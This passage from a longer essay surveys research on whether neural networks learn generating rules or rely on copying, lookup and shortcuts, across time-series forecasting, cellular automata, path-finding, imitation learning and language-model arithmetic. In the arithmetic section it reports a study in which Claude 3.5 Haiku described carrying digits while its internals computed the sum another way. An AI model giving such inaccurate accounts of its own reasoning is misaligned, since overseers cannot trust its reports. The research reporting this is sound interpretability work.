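Time-series foundation models are networks trained on huge collections of numerical series. They forecast a new series from a short stretch of it, without further training. In *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) found that such models could compete with networks trained on the particular system, especially when data were scarce. The foundation models often preserved the shape of the attractor even after their individual forecasts had failed. Zhang and Gilpin identified copying from the context, which they called *context parroting*, as a simple mechanism behind this.

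*Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) implements the strategy as a short program that needs no training. The program compares the last D values of the series with every earlier run of D values and picks the closest. It then copies everything after that run, up to the end of the context, and repeats the copy until the forecast is long enough. If the context is 3, 7, 1, 5, 3.1, 6.9 and D is 2, the closest match to the last pair is 3, 7. The forecast is 1, 5, 3.1, 6.9, and then 1, 5 again.

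They compared the program with six foundation models on 135 simulated chaotic systems. Each predictor received 512 points of one variable and had to forecast the next 300, which is ten Lyapunov times. They repeated this from 20 random starting points per system. Copying had the lowest forecast error, and the attractors in its forecasts were the closest to the true ones. It needed about a million times less computation than Chronos, the best of the transformers. Chronos often copies too, whereas several other models drifted towards the average of the series.

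Results on other kinds of data were closer. The table gives the average absolute error at 50 steps.

| Series | Copying | Chronos | Best of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow (simulated) | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.382 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.684 |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Coupled oscillators (simulated) | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.004 |

The errors on the flow and the heart recordings varied so much between forecasts that the small gaps there mean little.

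Copying improves with a longer context at a rate that depends on the geometry of the attractor. If the context has L points and the attractor has dimension d, the distance to the closest earlier match shrinks roughly as

$$L^{-1/d}$$

and the one-step error shrinks with it. On a two-dimensional attractor, four times as much context halves the error. On a six-dimensional one, halving it takes 64 times as much. The measured rates followed this prediction fairly well across the systems, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Other researchers had found that language models also forecast such systems better with more context, again along a power law. It is tempting to read that improvement as a model gradually working out the equations, but closer matches would produce it too.

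Long-run statistics only partly guard against mistaking copying for learning the rule. A copied forecast repeats endlessly, like the million-cell table, so its true Lyapunov exponent is zero. But an estimate from a finite stretch can be positive, because the copied values are real values from a chaotic source. With 2,000 points of context, copying reproduced the frequency spectra of four example systems better than Chronos and DynaMix, a model built for dynamical systems.

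Zhang and Gilpin say that a model that can't beat copying has arguably failed to learn the physics. Beating copying is weaker evidence that a model has learned the physics. Chronos beats copying when the context is short, but the researchers think this is partly because it continues the local trend, which isn't the law of the system. They recommend tests that copying can't pass, such as inferring an unrecorded parameter or forecasting a regime absent from the context.

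### Cellular automata

We can check a model of a *cellular automaton* row by row against the true rule, which we can't do with a weather model. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to its own state and the states of its neighbours. In the elementary kind, the cells form a line, each is 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. That gives eight possible patterns, so a rule is a table with eight entries, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each rule's name comes from reading its entries as a binary number.

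| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value, Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next value, Rule 150 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Lookup is nearly the same as applying the generating rule here, because the rule is itself a table. How well lookup works depends on the size of the piece that the predictor matches. A predictor that stores neighbourhoods needs eight entries, and once it has them all, it agrees with the rule on every possible line. Storing whole lines of 200 cells would take 2²⁰⁰ entries, and the predictor would hardly ever meet the same line twice.

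A predictor that has seven entries right and one wrong gets 99% of cells right if the pattern with the wrong entry occurs in 1% of cells. If those cells are scattered independently, it gets all 200 cells in a line right with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. It does worse in free running, because its second prediction starts from a line that already contains two wrong cells on average, and each wrong cell is an input to three cells of the next line.

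Scoring each pattern separately reveals the fault, because the predictor scores 100% on seven patterns and 0% on the eighth. A predictor that had the whole rule but got a random 1% of its outputs wrong would have the same 99% and 13% scores, but it would score about 99% on every pattern.

### From known rules to unseen ones

Early experiments tested whether a network could handle rules it had not trained on. Aach, Goebbert and Jitsev (2021), in *Generalization over different cellular automata rules*, trained a network on 300 random variants of Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, with neighbourhoods of three sizes. The network predicted about 92% of cells correctly on new starting grids under the same rules, 78% on 30 new rules, and 70.5% on new rules with a larger neighbourhood than any in training. Guessing would have given about 51%. Much of the network's accuracy depended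 on the particular rules it had seen.

Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, used far more rules. His automata had 20 cells in a line and neighbourhoods of five cells, which gives 32 patterns and about 4.3 billion possible rules. He trained transformers on 950,000 sequences and tested them on rules absent from training. After seeing ten lines, a transformer predicted the cells of the next line with an accuracy of 0.96. Accuracy was 0.80 when it had to skip one line and predict the one after, and below 0.75 when it had to skip two or three.

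Burtsev then changed what the networks had to output in training.

| Training task | Next line but one | Further ahead (two or three lines skipped) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the line in question | 0.80 | below 0.75 |
| The next four lines together | 0.95 | about 0.75 |
| The line and the rule | 0.91 | about 0.85 |
| The line, with the rule supplied as input | nearly perfect | about 0.75 |

Having to state the rule helped most at the longer horizons. But at those horizons, the network that received the rule as an input did no better than the one that had to predict four lines, so failing to predict three lines ahead is poor evidence that a predictor lacks the rule. Burtsev attributed the difficulty to network depth. His networks needed at least 2 layers to predict one step ahead, 4 for two, 7 for three and 10 for four, perhaps because each further application of the rule took more layers.

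He concluded that the networks had abstracted a class of rules. However, the score of 0.96 is per cell. If errors were independent, only about 44% of the predicted lines would be entirely correct.

### Four levels of difficulty

Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, tested models on automata that ran on an 8 × 8 grid whose edges wrap around. A cell's next state depends on its own state and on how many of its eight neighbours are black, so a rule has 18 entries and there are 262,144 possible rules. Guo and Liu kept half of these rules out of training. A model received eight frames and had to produce the next eight, and they counted its forecast as correct only if all 512 cells were correct.

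The tests had four levels of difficulty. In the easiest, the rule is always the Game of Life. The second level uses new grids under any of the training rules, and the third uses grids under unseen rules. In the hardest, the rule is unseen and the forecast needs at least one entry that never appears in the eight observed frames. The figures are percentages of completely correct forecasts.

| Model | Game of Life | Training rules | Unseen rules | Unseen rules, answer absent |
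|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 24.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional network | 100 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 10.0 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 100 | 28.7 | 25.8 | 5.3 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, with added neighbourhoods | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 73.2 |
| Paired memory, one lookup | 100 | 100 | 100 | 42.2 |
| Paired memory, four lookups | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |

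The *convolutional network*, which applies the same small filters everywhere on the grid, predicted 96.3% of cells correctly under unseen rules. If its errors had been independent, about four forecasts in a billion would have been flawless. In fact, 18.9% were flawless, so the errors must have been concentrated in the remaining forecasts.

The *diffusion model* starts from noise and cleans up all eight future frames together. It failed even on the Game of Life because no frame was final when the model computed the frames that depend on it. In a related model, finishing the frames in order with the same weights raised the success rate on unseen rules from 4.7% to 76.3%. Those weights already contained much of what the forecast needed, so the low success rate was largely due to how the frames were generated.

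The convolutional network and the plain transformers had a different problem. They did not reliably learn to connect a cell's situation in one frame with its outcome in the next. A model needs that connection to use an unseen rule, because it has to identify a cell's current situation, find an earlier cell in the same situation, and copy what that cell became. Five times as much training didn't help the convolutional network. Some transformer runs never got beyond a forecast that ignored the observed frames, which is right 4.1% of the time, and the largest transformer did worse than the one with four layers. When Guo and Liu attached to each cell its neighbourhood in the previous frame, the two-layer transformer went from 25.8% to 99.9%. The model in the last two rows stores every situation with its outcome. The version with one lookup has 2,600 parameters and was exact under unseen rules,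 while a standard transformer with 6.6 million was not.

All the models did nearly as well under unseen rules as under training rules. If they had memorised the training rules, they should have done much worse under unseen ones, as Aach and colleagues' network did. These models were working from the frames they were given, and the successful repairs made them better at looking things up.

In this task, lookup is also the right thing to do. Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Induction Heads*, worked out the best possible forecast when each entry of a rule is drawn at random, independently of the others. Let c be the current pattern and n_c the number of times it has occurred so far, and let n_{c,y} be the number of those times that y followed. With V possible states, the best forecast gives y the probability

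$$\frac{n_{c,y} + \alpha}{n_c + V\alpha}$$

where α describes how mixed the outcomes of a pattern tend to be. With two states and α = 1, a pattern that has led to a 1 on all four earlier occasions gets a probability of 5/6 for another 1. For a deterministic rule α shrinks to zero, and a single earlier occurrence settles the matter. For a pattern that has not occurred, the formula gives 1/V, which is a blind guess.

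Kazemian and colleagues trained two-layer transformers that came within 0.005 nats of this optimum on random rules and continued deterministic ones almost perfectly, including rules absent from training. The first layer's attention gathered the neighbourhood, and the second layer's attention went to earlier cells with the same neighbourhood. Two layers can therefore be enough, so the poor performance of Guo and Liu's two-layer transformer reflects what it learned in their set-up more than what such a network can represent.

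Counting can't help at the hardest level, where the pattern has no precedent. Guo and Liu made the task solvable by linking some of the entries in the rules they used at this level, so that a white cell with three black neighbours has the opposite outcome to a black cell with three, and likewise for four. A model that can't find the first situation in the frames can look for the second and reverse its outcome. The paired memory with one lookup fell from 100% to 42.2%. With four lookups, and a training loss that gave extra weight to the rare cells that need this step, it reached 99.5%. This takes more than matching, because the model must have learned a regularity that all the rules at this level share. The training data contained examples of this regularity, though only 0.18% of the training cells required it.

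### Hidden patterns

A stricter test removes an entry of the rule from training altogether. Gray (2026) did this in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* with Rule 150, under which the next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1. Such rules are hard to learn because no single cell or pair of cells gives any information about the outcome when the inputs are random. When So and colleagues compared three elementary rules under identical training, their networks learned Rule 110 quickly but had trouble generalising Rule 150.

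The same property defeats prediction by similarity. Take one pattern away and let the other seven vote on its outcome. Three of them differ from it in one cell and have the opposite outcome, three differ in two cells and have the same outcome, and one differs in all three and has the opposite outcome. If patterns at distance k vote with weight w_k, the net vote for the correct answer is

$$-3w_1 + 3w_2 - w_3$$

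This can't be positive as long as nearer patterns count at least as much as farther ones. Gray proves similar results for several standard interpolation methods, all of which give the wrong answer.

Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict four lines in a row and switched off the training signal wherever the hidden pattern occurred, so the networks never received its outcome as a target. They still received indirect evidence of it. If a network gets the hidden outcome wrong, the next line starts from a wrong cell, and under Rule 150 one wrong cell makes all three cells that depend on it wrong. Most of those cells have visible patterns, so training penalises the errors. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two lines of data determine the hidden outcome but one line does not.

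The transformers recovered the missing entry in 8 of 80 runs after 50 passes through the data. When patterns that had failed at first were given 220 passes, the transformers recovered it in 47 of 60 runs. In two runs with perfect scores, a formula fitted to the network's behaviour had the structure of Rule 150. For two of the eight patterns, some runs ended with a different rule that also fit the evidence, which is the same problem as with 31 and 32.

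Tests on a second rule, with neighbourhoods of five and 8 of its 32 patterns hidden, show that the information came from the training signal travelling back through the predicted lines. All ten runs succeeded when the network passed its probabilities from one line to the next, which allowed this. One in ten succeeded when the network first rounded the probabilities to 0 or 1. Networks trained on a single step never succeeded, and their accuracy on the hidden patterns was 63.1%, compared with 62.5% for always giving the most common answer.

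Gray's experiment excludes recall, because the network had no stored answer, and on Rule 150 it also excludes interpolation between similar patterns. The network inferred an unobserved output from its effects on later lines, which goes beyond lookup but required training data that included those effects. The experiment doesn't show that the network learned a parity rule from the seven visible entries and extended it to the eighth. A plain table of eight adjustable numbers, trained through several lines in the same way, could also fill in its missing entry, since the later errors disappear only when that entry is right.

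In another of Gray's experiments, transformers received numbers produced by two operations in succession and had to name the operations and compute a further result. He left one pair of operations out of training but included each operation in other pairs, so this tests new combinations of familiar operations. On four such pairs, the networks were right 28% to 73% of the time, while the interpolation methods were right at most 18% of the time. Training the networks without the written intermediate steps lowered every score, in one case from 73% to 29%.

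### Invented languages

Large language models are harder to test this way because nobody can remove every example of a rule from the internet text they are trained on. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead made up language rules whose correct outputs should be extremely rare in any text. They described each rule in ordinary English, without examples, and ran GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen 50 times on each rule.

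One set of prompts tests whether a model is following a rule or echoing the prompt. Two of the prompts contained the same list of rare letter pairs, such as "qw". The first asked for an ordinary English story anyway, and the second asked for a story in a language built from those pairs. In GPT-4o's cleaned-up answers, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the typical English story and 57% in the typical story in the invented language. For OLMo the figures were 0.6% and 71%. Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions, did not reliably distinguish the two prompts.

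The hardest task was a translation with about 17 conditions, covering word order, tense and punctuation. The correct answer shares no characters with the prompt, so a model can't assemble it by copying. On a similarity scale where 1 is an exact match with the answer key, the median was 0.65 for Qwen when it wrote out its reasoning first, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen's answer was sometimes an exact match.

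Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated passages. They then used Infini-gram, an n-gram model that can match runs of any length, to continue 12 versions of the translation prompts. It produced a correct next token for one version, and not in the right order. These results make recall and n-gram lookup poor explanations, at least for models trained on those collections. The collections include OLMo's data, but the companies behind GPT-4o and Qwen have not published theirs, so the check is weakest for the models that did best on the hardest task.

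The researchers present these results as initial. The tests also measure a different ability from the automaton experiments, because the prompt states the rule and the model has to apply it. Part of that is retrieval, as when a model finds the line that assigns an ending to the past tense and copies the ending. Combining 17 such conditions in one sentence is not retrieval, and only one of the five models came close to doing it.

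## Prediction by shortcuts and partial rules

A predictor with no stored or earlier case to look up can still compute an answer without using the generating rule. Some procedures for doing this work only if the predictor is given the true past at every step, as it is in a one-step test.

### A path-finding task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a small task in which this happens. Several branches run outward from a central start node, and one ends at a goal. The network receives all the connections in shuffled order, each written with the node nearer the centre first. It then receives the start and the goal, and must write out the path between them, beginning at the start. Every graph has new random labels, so remembering earlier graphs doesn't help.

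The path is easy to find backwards because only one connection leads into each node on a branch. A predictor that starts at the goal and keeps stepping back will reach the centre without having to choose between connections. It can then write the nodes in forward order.

Next-token training offers an easier method. When the network has to predict the sixth node, its input already contains the true fifth node, so it only has to find the connection that begins with the fifth node and copy the other end. This works at every step except the first, where the start node has several connections. With five branches and ten steps, a network that guesses the first step and reads off the rest has a one-step accuracy of

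$$\frac{1/5 + 9}{10} = 92\%$$

but gets only 20% of whole paths right. In free running it usually picks a wrong branch and then follows it without error to the wrong end.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. They trained networks on 200,000 graphs of each shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows the percentage of whole paths that GPT-2 Large, an older language model from OpenAI, got right after each of three kinds of training.

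| Branches | Nodes per path, with the start | Guessing a branch | Ordinary training | True path hidden | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

After ordinary training, the network did no better than guessing a branch. The same was true of a small transformer and of Mamba, which has a different design. To confirm the mechanism, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node and let the network continue. On every shape except the one with 20 branches, GPT-2 Large followed the given branch to its end at least 99.7% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

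The networks fail at the first step and make almost no mistakes afterwards, so this is different from compounding error. Once a network can read off the later nodes, its errors on them are close to zero and no longer help it learn. Only the first node is left to train it to trace backwards, and a single node gives very little guidance. A network that gets nine of ten backward steps right still answers no better than a guess, so partial progress doesn't reduce its error. Under Bachmann and Nagarajan's assumptions, a learner with ten candidate operations for each of ten steps would have to search through ten billion combinations. When they trained GPT-2 Large on the first node alone, it still got only 18.9% right with five branches. More data wouldn't help, because reading off the later nodes works on every graph. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025)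 adds that the network fits the training data perfectly by memorising the first node of each training graph.

The last two columns of the table show two ways around the problem. In one, the researchers replaced the true path in the input with dummy tokens, so the network had to work out all the nodes from the graph. GPT-2 Large solved the easier graphs and learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it was tracing backwards. But this training is hard, and the small transformer succeeded only on the simplest graph. In the other, the path was written from goal to start. This worked much more reliably, because each node then follows from the previous one by a step of the correct procedure. The same architecture and training objective can therefore learn the rule or fail to learn it, depending on the order in which the answer is written.

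Bachmann and Nagarajan say that they didn't test very large models and don't know whether the failure affects ordinary text. Later work has mostly looked for other remedies:

- *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps ordinary training but inserts a later node of the path into the training text as a subgoal. On a graph with two branches of ten nodes, one version could solve the task with subgoals that it generated itself.
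- *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well. It reports success on every graph shape it tried, while three methods that predict several tokens at once each failed on some.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) pointed out that standard language models can represent the solution, but left open whether ordinary training can find it. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) tested the explanation using a tree-shaped graph in which the previous node doesn't reveal the next one. Networks with ordinary training then began to learn to plan, as the explanation predicts. Networks trained on several tokens at once still did better, so the cheat is probably not the only weakness of next-token training.

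### Copying the last action

The true past can also reveal the answer in imitation learning, where a program called a *policy* trains on recordings of an expert and predicts the expert's next action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes in every frame until the light turns green, and then accelerates. A policy that repeats the expert's last action is wrong only in the frame where the expert changes pedals, so over 200 frames it is 99.5% accurate. When the policy drives the car itself, it repeats its own last action instead, so it keeps braking and the car never moves.

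This policy is the persistence forecast applied to actions, so its skill against persistence is zero. It is still a good predictor for someone who only wants to forecast the expert's next action and can always see the previous one.

A policy can copy the last action without receiving it directly. Developers often supply several recent frames because a single camera image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, and a policy can work out the last action from the difference between two frames. Researchers had repeatedly found that policies with several frames drove worse than policies with one. Wen and colleagues stress that the policies with more frames still predicted the expert's actions better on recordings held out from training. That rules out ordinary overfitting, and it means that choosing a policy by its one-step score could select the one that drives worse.

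They looked for copying in six simulated robot tasks by training a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. If a policy mostly copies, its actions should be easier to predict this way than the expert's, and in all six tasks they were. For a humanoid, the squared error was 0.69 on the expert's actions and 0.018 on the policy's. For a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, the errors were 0.098 and 0.030. Across the tasks, the policies whose actions were most predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn the least reward. One walking robot fell because its knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some half-cheetahs never started to run.

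To fix this, they trained the policy against a second network that tries to recover the last action from the policy's internal summary of the frames. Removing all information about the last action would do harm, because the next action is usually the same. They therefore gave the second network the next action as an input, so that training pushed the policy to discard only the information about the last action that isn't shared with the next one. This improved performance considerably and needed only the recordings, with no further access to the expert or the simulator.

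*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists several earlier reports of the problem under different names, including "inertia" and "causal confusion". It also notes that copying can hold a policy back even when extra frames improve it overall. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) extended the remedies to camera images with a network designed to avoid copying. The problem was still common enough in 2025 for *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* to propose a benchmark for it in self-driving. That paper describes an earlier fix that hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

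### Shortcuts through a state machine

Copying the last action gives the wrong answer as soon as the expert changes course. Other shortcuts give the right answer every time, but by a different procedure from the source's. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied these in state machines. A *state machine* has a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input:

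$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here q is the state, σ the input and δ the table. A light switch, for example, has two states, on and off, and at each moment someone either presses it or doesn't. The direct way to find the state after 100 inputs is to apply the table 100 times. A transformer processes its whole input in a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than 100, so it can't use one layer per step.

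Liu and colleagues define a *shortcut* as an exact solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps, and they prove that one always exists. Their method combines inputs before working out the machine's state. Each input acts as a table that gives the next state for every possible current state, and two consecutive tables can be merged into one. The first layer merges neighbouring inputs into pairs, the second merges the pairs into fours, and seven layers are enough for 100 inputs because 2⁷ = 128.

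Many machines allow even shorter shortcuts. For the light switch, a single layer can count the presses and check whether the total is odd. Two layers are enough to track someone walking back and forth in a corridor with a wall at each end. The walker's position follows from which wall they last touched and their net number of steps since then. Liu and colleagues use a classical theorem, which breaks machines down into counters and resettable memories, to show that a large class of machines can be simulated with a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. The exceptions include a machine that tracks arbitrary shuffles of five objects. These exceptions need more layers as the sequence gets longer, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

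The proofs show only that such solutions exist, so Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences, although training was unstable. The networks were trained on at most a million of at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so they can't have memorised the answers. In a network trained on the corridor, some attention heads picked out the most recent contacts with the walls, as the two-layer construction requires. The researchers don't claim that the networks generally found the solutions in the proofs.

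These networks failed when the inputs changed. In training, each input to the light switch had a one-half probability of being a press. Accuracy fell as the researchers moved that probability away from one half in testing, and it was lowest on sequences with unusual numbers of presses. A counting shortcut would fail in this way. More than 99.99% of random 100-input sequences contain between 30 and 70 presses, so a network that counts presses gets almost no training on whether a total such as 85 is odd or even. A network that tracks only whether the light is on or off gets frequent training on both states, whatever the total. Recurrent networks, which work step by step, stayed perfectly accurate on the altered sequences and on longer ones. Transformers did too when Liu and colleagues trained them to write down each state before computing the next and to attend mainly to recent tokens, but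 this makes them slower because they again need one step per input.

Being exact on every input of a given length isn't enough to make a shortcut count as the rule, because a table of all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences would be exact too. Liu and colleagues exclude such tables by limiting how fast the network's width may grow. Counting presses and checking for an odd total is a much better candidate. It is short, and most people would say that someone who worked out the switch's position this way understood the switch. Although the switch doesn't count presses, this method is an extensional match at that length.

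For a fixed source and a fixed length, it seems reasonable to accept this as knowing the rule. The difference in procedure matters once the source or the length changes. Suppose the switch gains a reset button that always turns it off. The step-by-step table needs only a new entry for each state, but the shortcut has to be rebuilt to count presses since the last reset, because the total number of presses no longer determines the answer. Counting works at any length in principle, but the trained networks had learned which totals are odd only for the totals they had practised on.

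### How language models add

Arithmetic raises the same question in ordinary language models, which learned it from text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four openly available models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 8B treats every number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce the whole answer in a single prediction.

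They first found the components that matter by replacing activations with those from a different sum and seeing how the answer changed. When they kept only these components and fixed all the others at their average activity, the model retained 96% of its performance on their measure. In each later layer, about 200 neurons per operation, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a property of one number, such as whether it is even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to a pattern like these. No single neuron determines the answer, but each raises the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score.

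Narrow rules can together identify an exact answer if each one excludes answers that the others allow. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third.

To test whether the model depends on these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on sums that fit the pattern, and by less on other sums. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both at the end of training and at every earlier stage they checked. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or stored sums. The wrong answers fit this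 account only loosely. Sums that the model got wrong involved more of these neurons on average, but the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

The researchers chose the categories of pattern themselves and acknowledge that this may have shaped what they found. They also note that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently, since the method taught in school depends on separate digits.

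*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mixture in Anthropic's own model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, and a parallel path works out the last digit exactly. Here the first path gives an estimate near 92, and the second gives a last digit of 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. This method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If the estimate were further off, the answer would typically have the correct last digit but be wrong by ten.

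When someone asked Claude how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own method for doing arithmetic internally. Both methods give 95, so the inaccuracy of the explanation can't be detected from correct answers, but it could be detected from mistakes, because forgetting to carry and misjudging the size of a sum cause errors on different problems. Anthropic cautions that its technique captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

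The step that handles the last digit also works when the addition isn't written out. The researchers found that the component that responds to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 was also active when the model predicted the publication year of a journal article. The volume number ended in 6, and the year before the journal's founding ended in 9. When they replaced the component with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A partial rule can therefore be quite general within its part of the problem.

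### One calculator or many rules

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a more unified mechanism. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model that Nikankin and colleagues studied, uses one decimal addition mechanism for many tasks. To work out what month comes six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 and converts the result to February. The mechanism represents each number as a position on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 10, for example, tracks the last digit, like a dial with ten marks. *A Polyphonic Conception* argues that people can expect the mechanism to handle new sums as long as it continues to control the model's answers.

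The two accounts may be closer than they sound. A neuron that responds to even numbers uses the circle with period 2, and the same work counts Nikankin and colleagues' results as evidence for the circles. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as only one part of a larger mixture. The disagreement is partly about whether to describe individual neurons or the system they form. Even if each part is a heuristic, the whole may not be, because rules that each fail alone can be exact together. The important question is whether the combination keeps working outside the range that training covered.

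Adding long numbers is a natural test, and leading models from 2025 did poorly on it. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that all the models it tested became inaccurate as the numbers grew longer. In many of the errors, the model either misaligned the two numbers or made a *close carry error*, which means carrying when a column adds up to 9 or failing to carry when it adds up to 10. Together, these two kinds of mistake made up 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

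The close carry errors were largely consistent with an independent chance of failing at each column whose digits add up to 9 or 10. About 19 in every 100 columns do so when the digits are random, so these errors compound as the numbers get longer. Because the mistakes cluster at the border between 9 and 10, they look more like the result of estimating whether a column is large enough to carry than of knowing the rule and executing it imperfectly, which independent errors might otherwise suggest. A person who adds digit by digit could forget a carry just as easily when a column adds up to 17. This is only an inference from the pattern of errors, since *AI-rithmetic* examined the models' answers and not their internals.

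Carries also make the order of writing matter, as it did in the path-finding task. The first digit of 4,999 + 5,001 depends on a carry that starts in the last column, so a model that writes from left to right has to work out the whole chain before it writes anything. A model that writes from right to left needs only the previous column to find the carry. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that if two digits add up to 9 and the answer digit below them is 0, a carry must have come in and another must go out, while if the answer digit is 9, there was no carry. Here too, the digits already written reveal the next step, but using them is part of a correct method. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer on three-digit sums, it learned fastest with the answer reversed, more slowly with the true answer hidden, and slowest in the usual format.

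There is some evidence that models represent carries internally. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that a model's activations group by the digit it is about to write and, within each group, separate by the incoming carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), however, questions whether models rely on the addition circuits that researchers have found, and notes that carries remain hard even for recent reasoning models. It finds no consensus on whether models reason abstractly or depend on memorisation and heuristics, and suggests the answer is probably a mixture.

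A single model may also use several procedures. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fitted a simple curve to the accuracy of three models on addition as the numbers grew longer. The curve matched two of them but failed completely for Gemini Pro, whose errors followed no regular pattern. The researchers then wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and made the model split each number into digits and write out every step. With this prompt, Gemini Pro's accuracy followed the curve. The researchers suspect that without it, the model had been using different methods for different lengths. If so, its score on short sums is weak evidence of the method it would use on long ones.

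## Correct next steps without the correct state

The same next step is often possible in many different states of a source. A driver can go straight on at most street corners in Manhattan. A predictor can therefore name a possible next step most of the time without knowing which state the source is in. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed tests to detect this and applied them to networks whose predicted next steps were almost always possible.

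### Exact and nearly exact prediction

The tests apply to sources that are *deterministic finite automata*. Such an automaton is a state machine, like the light switch, whose inputs are tokens. It has a start state and a set of accepting states, and a sequence of tokens is valid if it leads from the start state to an accepting state. Vafa and colleagues use a simple kind in which every state is accepting except one, the rejecting state, and no token leads out of it. When a traffic light has just turned green, "amber" leads to the amber state and "red" leads to the rejecting state. The automaton's *language* is the set of sequences that never reach the rejecting state.

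Only the possibility of a step matters here, not how likely it is. A predictor *accepts* a token if it gives it a probability above zero, and it accepts a longer continuation if it accepts each token in turn. Let L^W(q) be the continuations that are valid from state q of the automaton W, and L^m(s) those that the predictor m accepts after the sequence s. If q(s) is the state that s leads to, the predictor *recovers* the automaton when

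$$L^m(s) = L^W(q(s)) \quad \text{for every valid sequence } s$$

This is extensional match on the question of which sequences are possible.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a predictor recovers the automaton if and only if, after every valid sequence, it accepts exactly the valid next tokens. A predictor that recovers the automaton accepts exactly the valid continuations of every length, including single tokens. Conversely, a longer continuation can be checked one token at a time. As long as the predictor and the automaton have both accepted every token so far, the sequence is valid, so they also agree on the next token. Perfect next-token prediction is therefore enough to recover the whole language, whatever the predictor does internally.

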